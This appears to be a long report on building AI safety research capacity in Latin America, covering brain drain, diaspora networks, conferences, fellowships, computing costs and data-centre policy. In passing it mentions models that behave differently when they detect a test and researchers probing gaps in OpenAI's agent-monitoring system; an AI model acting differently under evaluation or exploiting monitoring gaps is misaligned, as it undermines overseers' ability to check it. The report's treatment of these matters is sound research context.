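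TDR, a tropical disease programme linked to the World Health Organization, relies on jobs instead of visas to get its trainees to return. They must have worked for at least a year at an organisation in a low- or middle-income country and have a contract that guarantees them the same or an equivalent post when they return. *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries* reports that only 4% of respondents stayed in a high-income country. People who had taken jobs abroad may have been less likely to answer, but the figure would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that most did not stay.

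Training can drain researchers from a region if there are no jobs for them there afterwards. *Strengthening health research capacity for postgraduate trainees*, an evaluation of a research programme meant to build capacity in Africa, quotes a doctoral student who chose an opening in Europe because there were so few at home: "The capacity benefits Europe, whose capacity is already established."

Temporary return grants are a middle option between a guaranteed job and no job. UPCH, a university in Lima, pays returning PhDs a relatively high salary for one or two years while they look for research funding. *Strategies for Aspiring Biomedical Researchers in Resource-Limited Environments* calls this very successful but doesn't report how many stayed. At BAISH's senior salary, two years would cost $72,000. Other conditions may be harder to provide than salary, however. Thorn and Holm-Nielsen (2006),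 in *International Mobility of Researchers and Scientists*, concluded that once pay is reasonable, decisions about returning depend mainly on the quality of the research environment and on how the profession rewards good work.

### Help from people who stay abroad

An emigrant who never returns can still send back news, contacts and ideas. *Brain drain or brain bank?* (Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues, 2011) tests whether this makes up for the loss, using 793 patents by inventors in India from 1981 to 2000. An inventor who cites an earlier patent probably learned something from it. The researchers matched each cited patent with one of the same age and technology that the inventor had not cited. They then checked whether the cited patents were more likely than the uncited ones to come from inventors in India, or from emigrants, whom they identified by surname.

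In this table, 100 is the chance of learning from a foreign inventor with no connection to India.

| Patents by inventors in India | From an inventor in India | From an Indian emigrant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 181 | 114 |
| Computing and communications | 112* | 116* |
| Most cited 5% | 135* | 202 |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from 100.

On average, an inventor who leaves India becomes 37% less useful as a source of knowledge for those who stay (114 compared with 181). India also loses the inventor's own work. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, even if inventors gain nothing from being near one another, emigration can increase the country's total access to knowledge only if the figure for emigrants is above 200. Part of emigrants' small advantage came from multinational companies, whose staff in India often cited Indian colleagues abroad.

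For the most important inventions, however, inventors learned more from emigrants than from people in India. There were only 38 of these patents, so this may partly be luck, but it is plausible that the best work depends most on knowing what is happening at the frontier. In computing, the field closest to AI safety, distance seems to have made little difference. That is encouraging for a researcher in Bogotá, but the evidence comes from patents, which are public, and much of the useful knowledge in AI safety is not.

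Emigration can also weaken links between countries. Batista and colleagues describe a study of the countries that joined the European Union in its eastward enlargement, which found that cross-border collaboration fell as researchers with international contacts moved west.

A more hopeful argument is that the chance to emigrate makes more people train, and many of them then stay. When the United States offered more visas to Filipino nurses, the Philippines licensed nine new nurses for each additional one who left. Private colleges could open new nursing programmes quickly. Indian students likewise took up computer science when American visas became easier to get. The prospect of a fellowship in London may attract Latin American students to AI safety, and those who miss out will still have learned useful programming and statistics. But the region's safety programmes already lack organisers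 and supervisors, so they could not expand as Philippine nursing colleges did.

### Two state programmes for scientists abroad

Latin American governments have tried both to organise their emigrant scientists and to bring them home. Colombia's science agency, Colciencias, set up Red Caldas in 1991 to connect Colombian researchers abroad with one another and with laboratories at home. Members formed local groups in many countries, exchanged news by email and began some joint projects. The network attracted a lot of attention as an alternative to persuading people to return. It had largely faded by the end of the decade, as support from Colciencias became less reliable. Fernando Chaparro, a former director of the agency, and two colleagues later wrote about the network in *Promise and Frustration of Diaspora Networks*.

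Volunteers abroad can keep a mailing list going without government support. Finding a laboratory in Medellín that wants to work with them, agreeing on a project and getting it funded is harder, and needed a steady office in Bogotá.

Argentina's RAICES ("roots") programme has a fund that helps pay the moving costs of scientists who return permanently. A 2008 law made the programme state policy, and in 2013 the government celebrated its thousandth returnee. This was an achievement, but it depended on the science budget, because most returnees needed public jobs and grants. After the cuts under Milei, help with moving costs was no longer much of an incentive to return, and some earlier returnees were presumably looking abroad again.

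Neither history includes a comparison group, so there is no way to tell how many of the thousand would have gone back to Argentina anyway. *Return Migration and Human Capital Flows*, which uses the employment histories of about 450 million people, found that 38% of skilled migrants return to their countries within ten years. Counting every returnee as a success therefore overstates a programme's effect.

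### Latin American safety researchers abroad

AI safety already has a small Latin American diaspora. Renan Araújo, who worked on Condor Camp, is at IAPS, an American policy institute. Jonathan Dannevig, from Argentina, is at ERA, which runs research fellowships in Cambridge. Clarissa Rios Rojas, from Peru, is at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also in Cambridge. Caio Vieira Machado, from Brazil, works at The Future Society, another policy organisation. Researchers from the region who work abroad also judged and mentored at the Bogotá hackathon.

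A weekend of judging is useful, but it does not solve the shortage of supervisors. Fifteen emigrants could supervise AISAR's 15 scholars by each giving two hours a week for six months, or one full-time returnee could do most of the supervision. The emigrants would cost almost nothing and bring a wider range of expertise, but they would be hard to replace when deadlines at work took priority, and they could not help in person. Many of the best-known emigrants also work on policy, which does not help a student work out why an experiment failed.

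A mentoring network could avoid some of Red Caldas's problems by starting with specific projects and paying a coordinator in the home country. A half-time coordinator on BAISH's senior salary would cost $18,000 a year. The coordinator would match each scholar with one person abroad, arrange a substitute in advance, and record which pairs finished a paper.

The African results also bear on where a returnee should go. BAISH's founders already have co-authors abroad, so another well-connected person might add less in Buenos Aires than in Bogotá or at the Federal University of Goiás. But a returnee also needs colleagues. Fry and Ganguli excluded 65 of the 244 returnees because they could find no one publishing in a related field at those returnees' institutions. No university in Latin America has a technical alignment laboratory, so a returning specialist would be in much the same position unless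 people in neighbouring fields counted as colleagues. Fry and Ganguli counted malaria and tuberculosis researchers as colleagues of an HIV specialist. The equivalent for AI safety would be a computer science department with several professors of machine learning or security who might take up safety questions if somebody introduced them to the right people.

### Moving to a hub or staying

People in the field disagree about whether a talented young researcher in Latin America should try to move to a hub. The individual case for moving is strong. She would earn more, learn from experienced supervisors and probably publish more, as Kahn and MacGarvie's results for poorer countries suggest. She might also work directly on the models that matter most. Anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has a further reason to go, since a new institute in Bogotá might take fifteen years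 to become good.

Those who want more people to stay can point out that hubs attract many other good candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would write four papers a year in Berkeley and two in Bogotá. If she stays at home, the next candidate for the Berkeley job writes three. If she leaves, nobody takes up her work in Bogotá. The extra papers per year are:

- **Moving:** 4 − 3 = 1.
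- **Staying:** 2 − 0 = 2.

Staying is better in this case, even though she is half as productive. But if the next candidate for the Berkeley job would write only one paper, moving is better because it adds three. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how replaceable people are. The Cape Town fellowship had about 100 applicants for each place, so a beginner's replacement would probably be nearly as good. Senior researchers are scarce everywhere, so losing one does more harm than losing a beginner, both to Berkeley and to Bogotá.

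The calculation leaves out the people she would train. An extra supervisor matters more in a city that has none than in one that has fifty, and a good one might start a group that continues without her. But papers from Bogotá may have less influence on AI companies than the same work done where their staff can discuss it over lunch. If she works abroad, she might end up making models more capable, as some Brazilian emigrants did.

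Leaving for a few years and then returning will be the right compromise for many people, but it is harder for a whole community to plan on, because the people it most wants back may be the least likely to return. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the strongest Chinese scientists in the United States are less likely than others to go home. In the Indian patent data, inventors who later left had about 18 citations per patent, against just over two for those who stayed, while returnees were only slightly better than people with no record of having left.

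Young people with no job in safety research at home should probably take a good offer abroad, since staying would often mean leaving the field. A community that wants them back should keep them involved from the start, with a student to supervise or a joint project, rather than rely on a return rule. TDR's arrangement is better for the machine learning lecturers who could become the region's first supervisors. A lecturer could spend a year with an evaluation group in London while the university in Bogotá kept the post open, then return to a paid job with new skills and contacts. Most members of the region's student groups could not meet TDR's conditions, because they have no employer to promise them a job.

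## Conferences, schools and short visits

A year in London is hard to manage for a lecturer with small children or a heavy teaching load, even with a guaranteed job afterwards. A conference takes a week, and a research visit takes a month or two. The organisers of the largest AI conferences have also begun to hold some of them in Africa and Latin America, so researchers there can sometimes meet leading researchers close to home.

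### The meeting that a hurricane cancelled

People who go to conferences tend to be more active than those who don't and would have found more co-authors anyway, so comparing the two groups is misleading. A cancelled conference allowed a better comparison. In 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, so researchers could tell who would have met.

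In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) studied the cancellation with a difference-in-differences design. They listed everyone in the meeting's programmes from 2009 to 2012 and in those of a similar meeting that the Midwest Political Science Association holds each April, 17,467 academics in all. The Midwest meeting went ahead every year, so it indicates how co-authorship would have changed in 2012 without a hurricane. The researchers then looked for papers that people from the same meeting later wrote together. They left out papers presented at the meeting and any that appeared within a year of it, since their authors had probably done most of the work beforehand.

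Normally, about one participant in six later wrote with someone else from the meeting. The cancellation lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points (margin of error 0.7 to 4.1), or around 16%. Campos and her colleagues could detect the loss only between people at different institutions, who have fewer other chances to meet. Partnerships between people at two large institutions were the most likely to survive, which suggests that researchers at small universities depend more on conferences.

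The total number of papers did not detectably fall. People who missed the meeting seem to have found other co-authors, more often within their existing circles. When participants in the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, out of 149. Conferences therefore seem to improve people's choice of co-authors more than they increase output. The hurricane also cancelled the meeting's job fair, which could have caused some of the effect, but candidates that year found academic posts at the usual rate.

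In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, two of the same researchers, de Leon and McQuillin (2018), used the same two meetings and 29,142 articles. They found that presenting an article raised its chance of being cited within four years by five to six percentage points, or about 40%. The evidence was clearest for authors with little or moderate experience. Two years later, articles from the cancelled meeting were also harder to find online, so preparing for questions and hearing the answers may have helped people finish their work.

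These results may not apply to AI researchers in Latin America. About 81% of the political scientists worked in the United States, where someone who misses one meeting can easily attend another. A researcher in Bogotá has fewer alternatives, so one conference might help her more, but she may find it harder to follow up on a promising conversation. Political scientists mostly bring drafts, and about 71% of the articles had a single author. AI researchers usually work in teams and present finished papers that have been online for months, so a conference is less likely to improve them. AI workshops are more like the political science meetings because they accept unfinished work.

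### A week with a hundred biologists

Smaller meetings give people more time together. The Gordon Research Conferences bring 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, with one session at a time and free afternoons. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) traced 1,254 attendees of 15 Gordon conferences in biology held between 1992 and 1995. It matched each attendee with one or two researchers who did not attend but worked on the same subjects and had similar publication records.

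Attending raised collaboration with other participants by 9.4% for people who had never coauthored a paper with any of them, and by 19.5% for people who had. Junior researchers were 64% more likely than senior ones to form a collaboration, and people who lived near the site gained more than those from far away. As in political science, total collaboration did not detectably change.

The exact percentages are doubtful. People may attend because they are already looking for co-authors, so Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from each person's distance from the site, years of experience and similarity to the typical participant, then used the prediction instead of actual attendance. This works only if these factors affect collaboration solely by changing who attends. But distance and experience also affected how much attendees collaborated. Without the correction, the estimated increase for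 people with no earlier co-author at the meeting was roughly tenfold instead of 9.4%.

Chai and Freeman also interviewed 18 life scientists. One, from France, heard about microRNAs (small molecules that help control genes) in a railway station on the way to a conference, long before anyone published on them. Researchers outside the AI hubs can get this kind of early news through a meeting even if no joint paper follows.

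### Regular visits to Trieste

The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), near Trieste in Italy, pays for the same people to come back several times. According to ICTP, its founder, the physicist Abdus Salam, went home to Pakistan after a doctorate at Cambridge, but was so isolated there that he returned to Europe. He started the centre in 1964 with help from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, which thought isolation was perhaps the most important cause of the brain drain among physicists.

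Salam's solution was to make scientists who had a doctorate and a job in a developing country "Associates" of the centre. According to ICTP's *Associates Programme*, Associates from Arab countries receive a three-year appointment and make three visits of one to two months each. The visits total three to six months, so they can spend at least five-sixths of the appointment at their home university.

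The evidence that this attractive model works is thin. *The House that Abdus Built* (Roederer, 2006) credits the centre with stemming the brain drain, but it appeared in the magazine of the IAEA, which runs the centre with UNESCO and the Italian government. UNESCO (2024) found that 64% of the former students it surveyed had gone home after their training, compared with 38% of skilled migrants in general who return within ten years. However, people who went home may have been more willing to answer, and the 64% figure leaves out the Associates, who had jobs at home throughout.

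Few of the centre's visitors take part in its repeated-visit programmes. UNESCO's *Evaluation of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)* reports that the centre reached 53,050 scientists between 2013 and 2023, but counts only 366 in the Associates Programme and STEP, a similar scheme for doctoral students. If both figures cover the same years, that is less than 1%. A convincing study of the Associates Programme's effect would compare the later work of Associates with that of applicants who narrowly missed selection.

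The centre also helps some people leave their home countries. Freddy Cachazo, a physics student in Caracas, won a place on its year-long diploma course. In Physics Today's *From Beijing to Kigali, ICTP makes itself at home* (2014), he compared this to winning a lottery. He went on to a career at the Perimeter Institute in Canada.

In 2011 ICTP created its first partner institute, ICTP-SAIFR, in São Paulo with São Paulo State University and FAPESP, the state foundation that had paid for the *Xylella* genome. Agência FAPESP, the foundation's news service, reported that FAPESP would pay over five years for nine postdoctoral fellowships, workshops, and up to three visiting researchers at a time. *New Centers of Excellence*, a talk about the institute, reports that it held more than 350 schools, short courses and workshops in 15 years, or about 23 a year. ICTP-SAIFR (2024) argues that such events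 also help similar institutes recruit good doctoral students and postdocs.

FAPESP was still supporting the institute in 2026, so the partnership has outlasted every AI safety programme in Latin America. It brings foreign physicists to São Paulo, where they meet students who could not afford to go to Italy. These students also meet Brazilian physicists who might later supervise them.

### Visas and travel costs

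Many researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America need a visa to attend a conference in North America or Europe. In 2018 Canada refused visas to dozens of African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS and its workshops in Montreal. NeurIPS later gave attendees' visa difficulties as one reason for adding a second site in Mexico City. De Leon and McQuillin refer to a study by Orazbayev, who found that researchers cite each other's work less across borders with stricter immigration policies. This is a correlation, and countries with strict policies towards each other may have weaker scientific ties for other reasons.

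Moving a conference changes who needs a visa. Most South Americans can enter Brazil with an identity card, so Rio de Janeiro was much easier for them to reach than San Diego. Mexico City was harder for some of them than Rio, because in 2025 Mexico required visas from Brazilians, Ecuadorians and Peruvians. Mexico exempted people who already had a valid American visa, but this didn't help those who needed an alternative to San Diego because they lacked one.

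Applicants also have to spend money before they know whether they can travel. ICLR, another of the largest machine learning conferences, issued invitation letters for its 2026 meeting in Rio only to people who had registered to attend in person.

Grants cover a small share of these costs. ICLR paid for 250 researchers to attend its 2025 conference, about 2% of all participants (ICLR, 2026). Its priorities include students and people from underrepresented regions. For the Rio conference, it offered either prepaid registration and hotel nights or a refund of $400 to $1,500. People who chose the refund had to pay first and wait up to eight weeks after the conference for the money. A scholar on the Buenos Aires fellowship, which pays $600 a month, would have to pay up to two and a half months' income upfront. Paying for flights directly would help these applicants more than raising the maximum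 refund.

### NeurIPS in Mexico City and ICLR in Rio de Janeiro

NeurIPS held its main 2025 conference in San Diego and planned a smaller one for about 500 people in Mexico City, from 30 November to 5 December. NeurIPS (2025) counted 463 registrations there and about 24,500 in San Diego. Mexico City had eight workshops, compared with 55 in San Diego, and its participants watched the main invited talks on a screen. Students paid $200 to attend.

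The Mexican site mainly served authors who could not get to California. NeurIPS gave these authors priority, wherever they came from, and restricted registration for everyone else. The programme included about 240 posters, so people presenting their own work probably took a large share of the 463 places. This helped authors refused a US visa, but it left little room for Mexican students who had not yet published.

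ICLR moved its whole conference to Rio in April 2026. ICLR (2026) counted 377 participants from Brazil, the sixth-largest group, and no more than 200 from any other Latin American country. The table compares these figures with three other conferences held outside the United States, Canada and Europe.

| Conference | Participants | Local participants | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023, Kigali | 3,758 | 261 from Africa | 7% |
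| ICLR 2025, Singapore | 11,039 | 947 from Singapore | 9% |
| NeurIPS 2025, Mexico City | 463 | Not in the official figures | – |
| ICLR 2026, Rio de Janeiro | 9,954 | 377 from Brazil | 4% |

The ICLR totals include online participants. The African figure comes from a photograph of a slide in *ICLR 2023*, a local attendee's blog post about the conference.

Hosting raised local attendance. Only 16 Africans had registered for the previous in-person ICLR, in New Orleans. Brazil had at most 200 participants in Singapore, since it is not on the list of larger groups in ICLR (2025), so its attendance at least nearly doubled when it hosted. But a visiting conference mostly serves researchers who are already in the host country. Singapore, with about six million people, had two and a half times as many participants at its own conference as Brazil had at its own.

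Authorship would be a better measure of whether local researchers took part as equals, but neither conference's official figures break down papers by country, so there is no official count to compare with the 377. Some Brazilians presented work. For example, IIA-LNCC's *ICLR 2026* (2026) describes contributions by researchers associated with this public AI institute.

Distance also reduced the number of people Brazilians could meet. In-person attendance fell from 10,435 in Singapore to 7,054 in Rio, although ICLR accepted 45% more papers, and online participation rose from 604 to 2,900. Money was a similar problem in Kigali, where ICLR said the conference cost drastically more, partly because the venue could hold fewer people and sponsors gave less. The local blogger, who had no employer helping to pay, skipped the first three days partly because of the price.

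The hurricane study gives a rough idea of what such a conference leaves behind. If attending raised each Brazilian's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, the expected number who gained a co-author would be:

377 × 0.024 = 9 people.

This estimate could be too low, because AI papers have more authors than political science papers, or too high, because some of the 377 were online. Either way, it is a modest result for a conference of almost 10,000 people. A country would need to use the week for more than talks to gain much more.

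ICLR's programme in Rio did include safety. One of the 40 workshops was about AI systems that improve themselves, a central concern in AI safety, though the topic also attracts people who want to build such systems. One of the conference's two prizes for outstanding papers went to Philippe Laban and three colleagues, who found that leading language models did 39% worse on average when users revealed a task over several messages instead of all at once. This is a reliability problem, which Okolo's broad definition of AI safety includes, and a small laboratory can study it without training its own model.

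### Khipu, SALA and the Deep Learning Indaba

The large conferences have since moved elsewhere. NeurIPS (2026) chose Sydney as its main site this December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris and none in Latin America. No African country had more than 200 participants at ICLR in 2025 or 2026, but the list leaves out countries below that number, so it can't show whether the Kigali conference had a smaller lasting effect.

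The Deep Learning Indaba is a recurring meeting that brings African machine learning researchers together for lectures, practical classes and posters. It began in Johannesburg in 2017 and has since moved between cities across the continent. Local organisers hold smaller versions, called IndabaX, in individual countries. Khipu, a similar recurring meeting in Latin America, first took place in Montevideo in 2019, and its next edition is due in 2027.

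SALA, the Summit of AI in Latin America, met for four days in Quito in March 2026. *SALA 2026* (Nanton, 2026) describes talks and posters for young developers and researchers, including work by Nanton's team on removing personal details from health records in Buenos Aires. Her group photograph shows about 60 people, which is closer to the size of a Gordon conference than to that of ICLR. Pablo Samuel Castro, who works at Google DeepMind, directed the event. His role is a good example of how someone in a senior post abroad can help without moving back.

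SALA's programme was mostly about AI in general, but it put people interested in safety in contact with specialists. Vincent Mai of LawZero, a Canadian organisation that tries to design safer AI systems, gave a talk and joined a panel on whether Latin America needs its own foundation models. A Mexican student writing a thesis on model evaluation asked him about models that behave differently when they detect a test. She had discussed an international report on AI safety with her local group beforehand, so she brought their questions as well as her own. A student would be unlikely to get the same conversation at a conference of 10,000 people.

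Regular meetings also let participants build on earlier contacts, and the Gordon results suggest that people gain more from a meeting if they already have a co-author there. Organisers keep their lists of speakers, reviewers and sponsors, and they learn to raise money, which people in a city that hosts ICLR for a week have little need to do. Participants meet people from nearby countries with whom they can share students, apply for regional grants or organise a course.

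The two types of meeting can also help each other. IndabaX Rwanda met during ICLR in Kigali, and the local blogger got a pass for part of the conference through it. An existing network can find the right local students, arrange introductions and follow up after the visiting conference's organisers have left.

Regional meetings attract fewer people than visiting conferences do from the companies that build the most advanced models, and flights to them can still be expensive, for example from Buenos Aires to Quito. Safety groups would probably do better to add a two-day workshop to Khipu or SALA than to start a separate conference. A workshop would cost less and reach the machine learning professors whom the region's fellowships need as supervisors. Few of them would travel to an event only about safety. The workshop should also have enough specialists for useful introductions, because the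 hurricane study suggests that conferences mainly connect people who already work on related subjects. That result was weaker, however, among participants whose attendance was certain.

### A Trieste programme for AI safety

A safety organisation in London or Berkeley could offer lecturers the same terms as ICTP, with three visits over three years and a permanent job at home in between. At the $3,000 a month that the Cape Town fellowship pays, six months of living costs would come to $18,000 per lecturer, plus three return flights. Rent in London or Berkeley would probably require more. Fifteen lecturers would cost $270,000 over three years before flights, the same as the larger plan for the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. Two or three would be visiting at any time:

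15 lecturers × 6 months ÷ 36 months = 2.5.

This is about the number of visitors that FAPESP funded in São Paulo, but it would be a lot for a safety organisation with 20 or 30 staff. Several hosts could share the visitors, and they would also need money for supervision. The visits should probably be shorter and more frequent than in physics, because with annual visits, most of the models from a lecturer's last visit would be out of date by the next one.

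Unlike a student who moves abroad, each lecturer would keep teaching at home and could supervise local fellows between visits. That would help with the shortage of supervisors sooner than waiting for today's students to finish doctorates. But an evaluator who starts a project on a London organisation's computers, or on a model that a company has not released, may have to stop when the visit ends, whereas a theoretical physicist can continue at home with pen and paper.

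## Access to models and computing power

After a visit to London, an evaluator can continue some kinds of research at home with only a laptop and a paid account with an AI company. Other kinds require hours on expensive chips, or permission that can't be obtained with grant money.

### What three kinds of project cost

In prompt-based testing, a researcher sends requests to a model over the internet and analyses the answers. The AI company runs the model on its own computers and charges by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The researcher sees what the model writes but not the calculations behind it.

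Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, so they need an open-weight model and enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to hold it in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A second GPU leaves room to record these calculations.

Testing an unreleased model requires its developer's permission. The developer normally supplies the computing power, and the evaluators accept secrecy rules and may have to work at the developer's offices.

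The table gives an approximate budget for one project of each kind, run from South America. It assumes $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens, $3 an hour for a GPU, and the $3,000 a month that BAISH budgets for a senior post. Prices vary between providers and change often, so grant applicants will need to recalculate using current prices.

| | Prompt-based testing | Interpretability | Unreleased model |
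|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 for 3 months | 1 for 6 months | 2 for 2 months |
| Salaries | $9,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Computing | $1,140 | $6,240 | Developer pays |
| Travel | None | None | $13,500 |
| **Total** | **$10,140** | **$24,240** | **$25,500** |

The prompt-based project sends 1,000 requests to four models in two languages, five times each, producing 40,000 answers. At 200 tokens per request and 800 per answer, the answers cost $840, and grading them with another model costs about $300. The interpretability project uses two GPUs for 40 hours a week. The travel budget covers two flights at $1,500 and three weeks in San Francisco at $250 a day for each person.

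Computing is 11% of the first budget and 26% of the second, so a group that can pay a researcher can usually afford the computing too. The cost is a bigger obstacle for people without a grant. Participants in the Bogotá hackathon paid their own GPU bills. For comparison, $1,140 is almost two months of the AISAR stipend.

Some versions of these projects cost much more. An AI agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so it might read two million tokens and write 50,000 in one attempt at a long task. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would then cost about $5,600 for a single model, before any discount for repeated text. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 GPUs, and six months of work on it would cost $78,000, slightly more than the whole grant to AISAR.

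Small groups can reduce these costs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to free programs, such as Ollama, that run compressed models on ordinary computers. Compression stores each parameter less precisely. This can change a model's behaviour, so researchers should check important results on the uncompressed model.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) recommends methods that change only a small part of a model. One method finds the attention heads (components that control which earlier words the model draws on) most responsible for harmful answers in a given language, and adjusts only those. In the team's own tests, changing about 3% of the parameters made models safer in all ten languages and preserved their general abilities. For a model with eight billion parameters, training only 3% of them can reduce the memory needed from about 128 gigabytes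 to about 19, plus some working memory, which a good gaming computer can handle.

### Who can use which models in late 2026

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by some months. The lag makes little difference to much interpretability research, which aims to develop methods that will also work on later models. It matters more to a government that wants to know what the newest model can do.

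Anyone with a bank card can test most of the newest models through paid access, but not always every version. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. If a researcher in Bogotá tests whether Fable will help with a cyberattack and the request is refused, they may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. An informal student group would probably struggle to qualify for Mythos.

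Very few outsiders get deeper access to AI companies' internal systems and data. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR also examined internal data at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR and Redwood are both in Berkeley. AI companies have good reasons to choose evaluators with a record of keeping secrets, but evaluators struggle to build that record without access.

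Researchers without access can work for an organisation that has it. Two alumni of the South African camp, for example, worked for Britain's AI safety institute. This gives newcomers experience and a reference, although the institute decides what they test.

### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, about 72% of new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, with the remaining 18% spread across all other countries. These are the best recent estimates, and they come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, an American research organisation.

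The estimate relies largely on customs records. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, this method works because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. The report adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The Chinese figure is less certain, because smugglers do not declare their chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

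Latin America's small share is also spread unevenly across countries. Índice Latam (2025) credits Brazil with 121,000 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) of high-performance computing, compared with 8,582 in Argentina and 7,235 in Mexico. It describes Brazil's capacity as over 90% of the regional total, but these three figures put the share at about 88% at most. The figures also don't show how much of that capacity university researchers can use.

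Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). In Nigeria, only a quarter of the installed generating capacity is available, which weakens the case for buying machines there instead of renting them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The researchers called countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running them the "Compute South", and those with no GPUs for rent "Compute Deserts". Most evaluation involves running models, so a laboratory in the Compute South could do a lot of it locally. Laboratories in Compute Deserts can rent GPUs abroad unless the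 law forbids sending the data there, as it may with medical or court records.

Published papers suggest that the difference in computing power affects research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPUs reported in papers at leading language technology conferences. Papers involving China, Canada, the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were more likely than average to be in the top fifth for reported GPU capacity. Papers on AI agents and on evaluation typically reported more capacity than most others. However, greater capacity did not guarantee influence.

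### Telescope time in Chile

Chilean astronomers lived near some of the world's best telescopes but for decades had little chance to use them. American and European organisations began building observatories in northern Chile in the 1960s, attracted by more than 300 clear nights a year. *Reaching for the Stars* (Barandiaran, 2015) describes a 1963 convention that exempted the European Southern Observatory, an organisation of European states, from Chilean labour law and many taxes. The University of Chile belonged to AURA, the main American consortium, but most astronomers in the country had little access until the late 1990s.

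A land dispute created the opportunity to renegotiate. In 1993 the former owners of the site of ESO's new observatory went to court, claiming that the military government had taken the land illegally. They eventually lost, but by then politicians in the newly democratic Congress were asking what Chile gained from foreign science. On 5 September 1996 ESO signed a new agreement that promised 10% of its observing time to deserving projects by Chilean astronomers and an annual fund to develop astronomy in Chile.

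The terms are less generous than the 10% suggests. Half of it must go to joint projects with scientists from ESO's member countries, according to Barandiaran. Observatories in Hawaii give local institutions 15%, and those in Spain give 20%. *Astronomy in Chile (Then and Now)*, Tappert's overview from early 2026, describes 10% as the rule for telescopes throughout Chile, with different arrangements for those that survey the whole sky. Astronomers at Chilean institutions can use the full share only if they propose enough good projects, and at ESO an international committee judges the proposals. Even so, Physics Today put the total at about 1,000 nights a year.

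The profession grew quickly afterwards. Barandiaran reports 63 astronomers in 2005, twice as many as in 1993, and 40 doctoral students, up from five in the early 1990s. By January 2026 the Chilean Astronomical Society had 226 members, though this number includes students. Tappert lists 24 universities with astronomers eligible for Chilean telescope time, 13 of which offer a relevant doctorate.

It is hard to know how much of this growth the telescope time caused. Chile's scientific community doubled between 1990 and 2000, so a doubling of astronomers between 1993 and 2005 is not remarkable. The eightfold rise in doctoral students is more impressive, but *Growth of Astronomy Education in Chile* attributes much of it to a degree that the Catholic University started in 1998. Before then, the number of Chilean astronomers had stayed flat or fallen slightly for 35 years. The degree and the new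 agreement came two years apart, so their effects are hard to separate.

Argentina built a community of astronomers without a large telescope. In 1993 more than 150 astronomers attended its national astronomy congress, while Chile had about 30 working astronomers. Argentina's government had supported astronomy for longer than Chile's had.

Guaranteed telescope time attracted astronomers from abroad. In the late 2000s, Chilean institutions requested about twice the time available to them, while overall demand for ESO's telescopes was four to six times the supply. Some universities advertised this advantage to foreign astronomers. Physics Today reported that foreigners made up more than half of the astronomy faculty and about 90% of the postdocs. Barandiaran worries that this dominance makes it harder to build an independent national community. That seems too pessimistic, since foreign professors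 with permanent jobs in Chile can train Chilean students, and Latin American AI safety programmes lack supervisors more than anything else.

More access is not always worth the money. Around 2000 the Chilean government paid $9 million, plus $700,000 a year, for another 5% of the observing time on Gemini South, an American-led telescope. It hardly consulted the country's astronomers, who complained that they did not need the extra nights and that the purchase absorbed more than half of the annual budget for astronomy research.

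### Could countries with data centres ask for a share?

Brazil has already made a bargain similar to Chile's. Law 15.504, which President Lula signed in September 2026, suspends taxes on equipment for data centres. Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil* explains that, in return, companies must direct at least 10% of the computing and storage services they supply with that equipment to the domestic market. They can instead supply scientific institutions or the government, or spend an extra 10% of the equipment's value on research and development. In the poorer regions of the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the 10% supply requirement can fall to 8%.

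This does much less for researchers than the Chilean rule. A company can presumably meet the requirement by selling services to a Brazilian bank at the normal price. The law does not require it to supply universities or to give them anything free.

A telescope night is also much easier to define than computing capacity. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that an earlier version of the Brazilian scheme left regulators to decide whether capacity meant racks, electrical load or something else. A vague definition might let a company count storage space or its oldest chips towards the 10%.

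Safety researchers would not need anything close to 10%. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs, a 0.1% share would be ten. Running all year, they would supply:

10 × 8,760 = 87,600 GPU hours.

That is enough for 42 interpretability projects like the one in the table, more than the region's safety groups could currently staff. Money might be even more useful. The law's research option comes to $10 million on $100 million of equipment, while salaries for the ten-group evaluation pilot would cost $360,000 a year.

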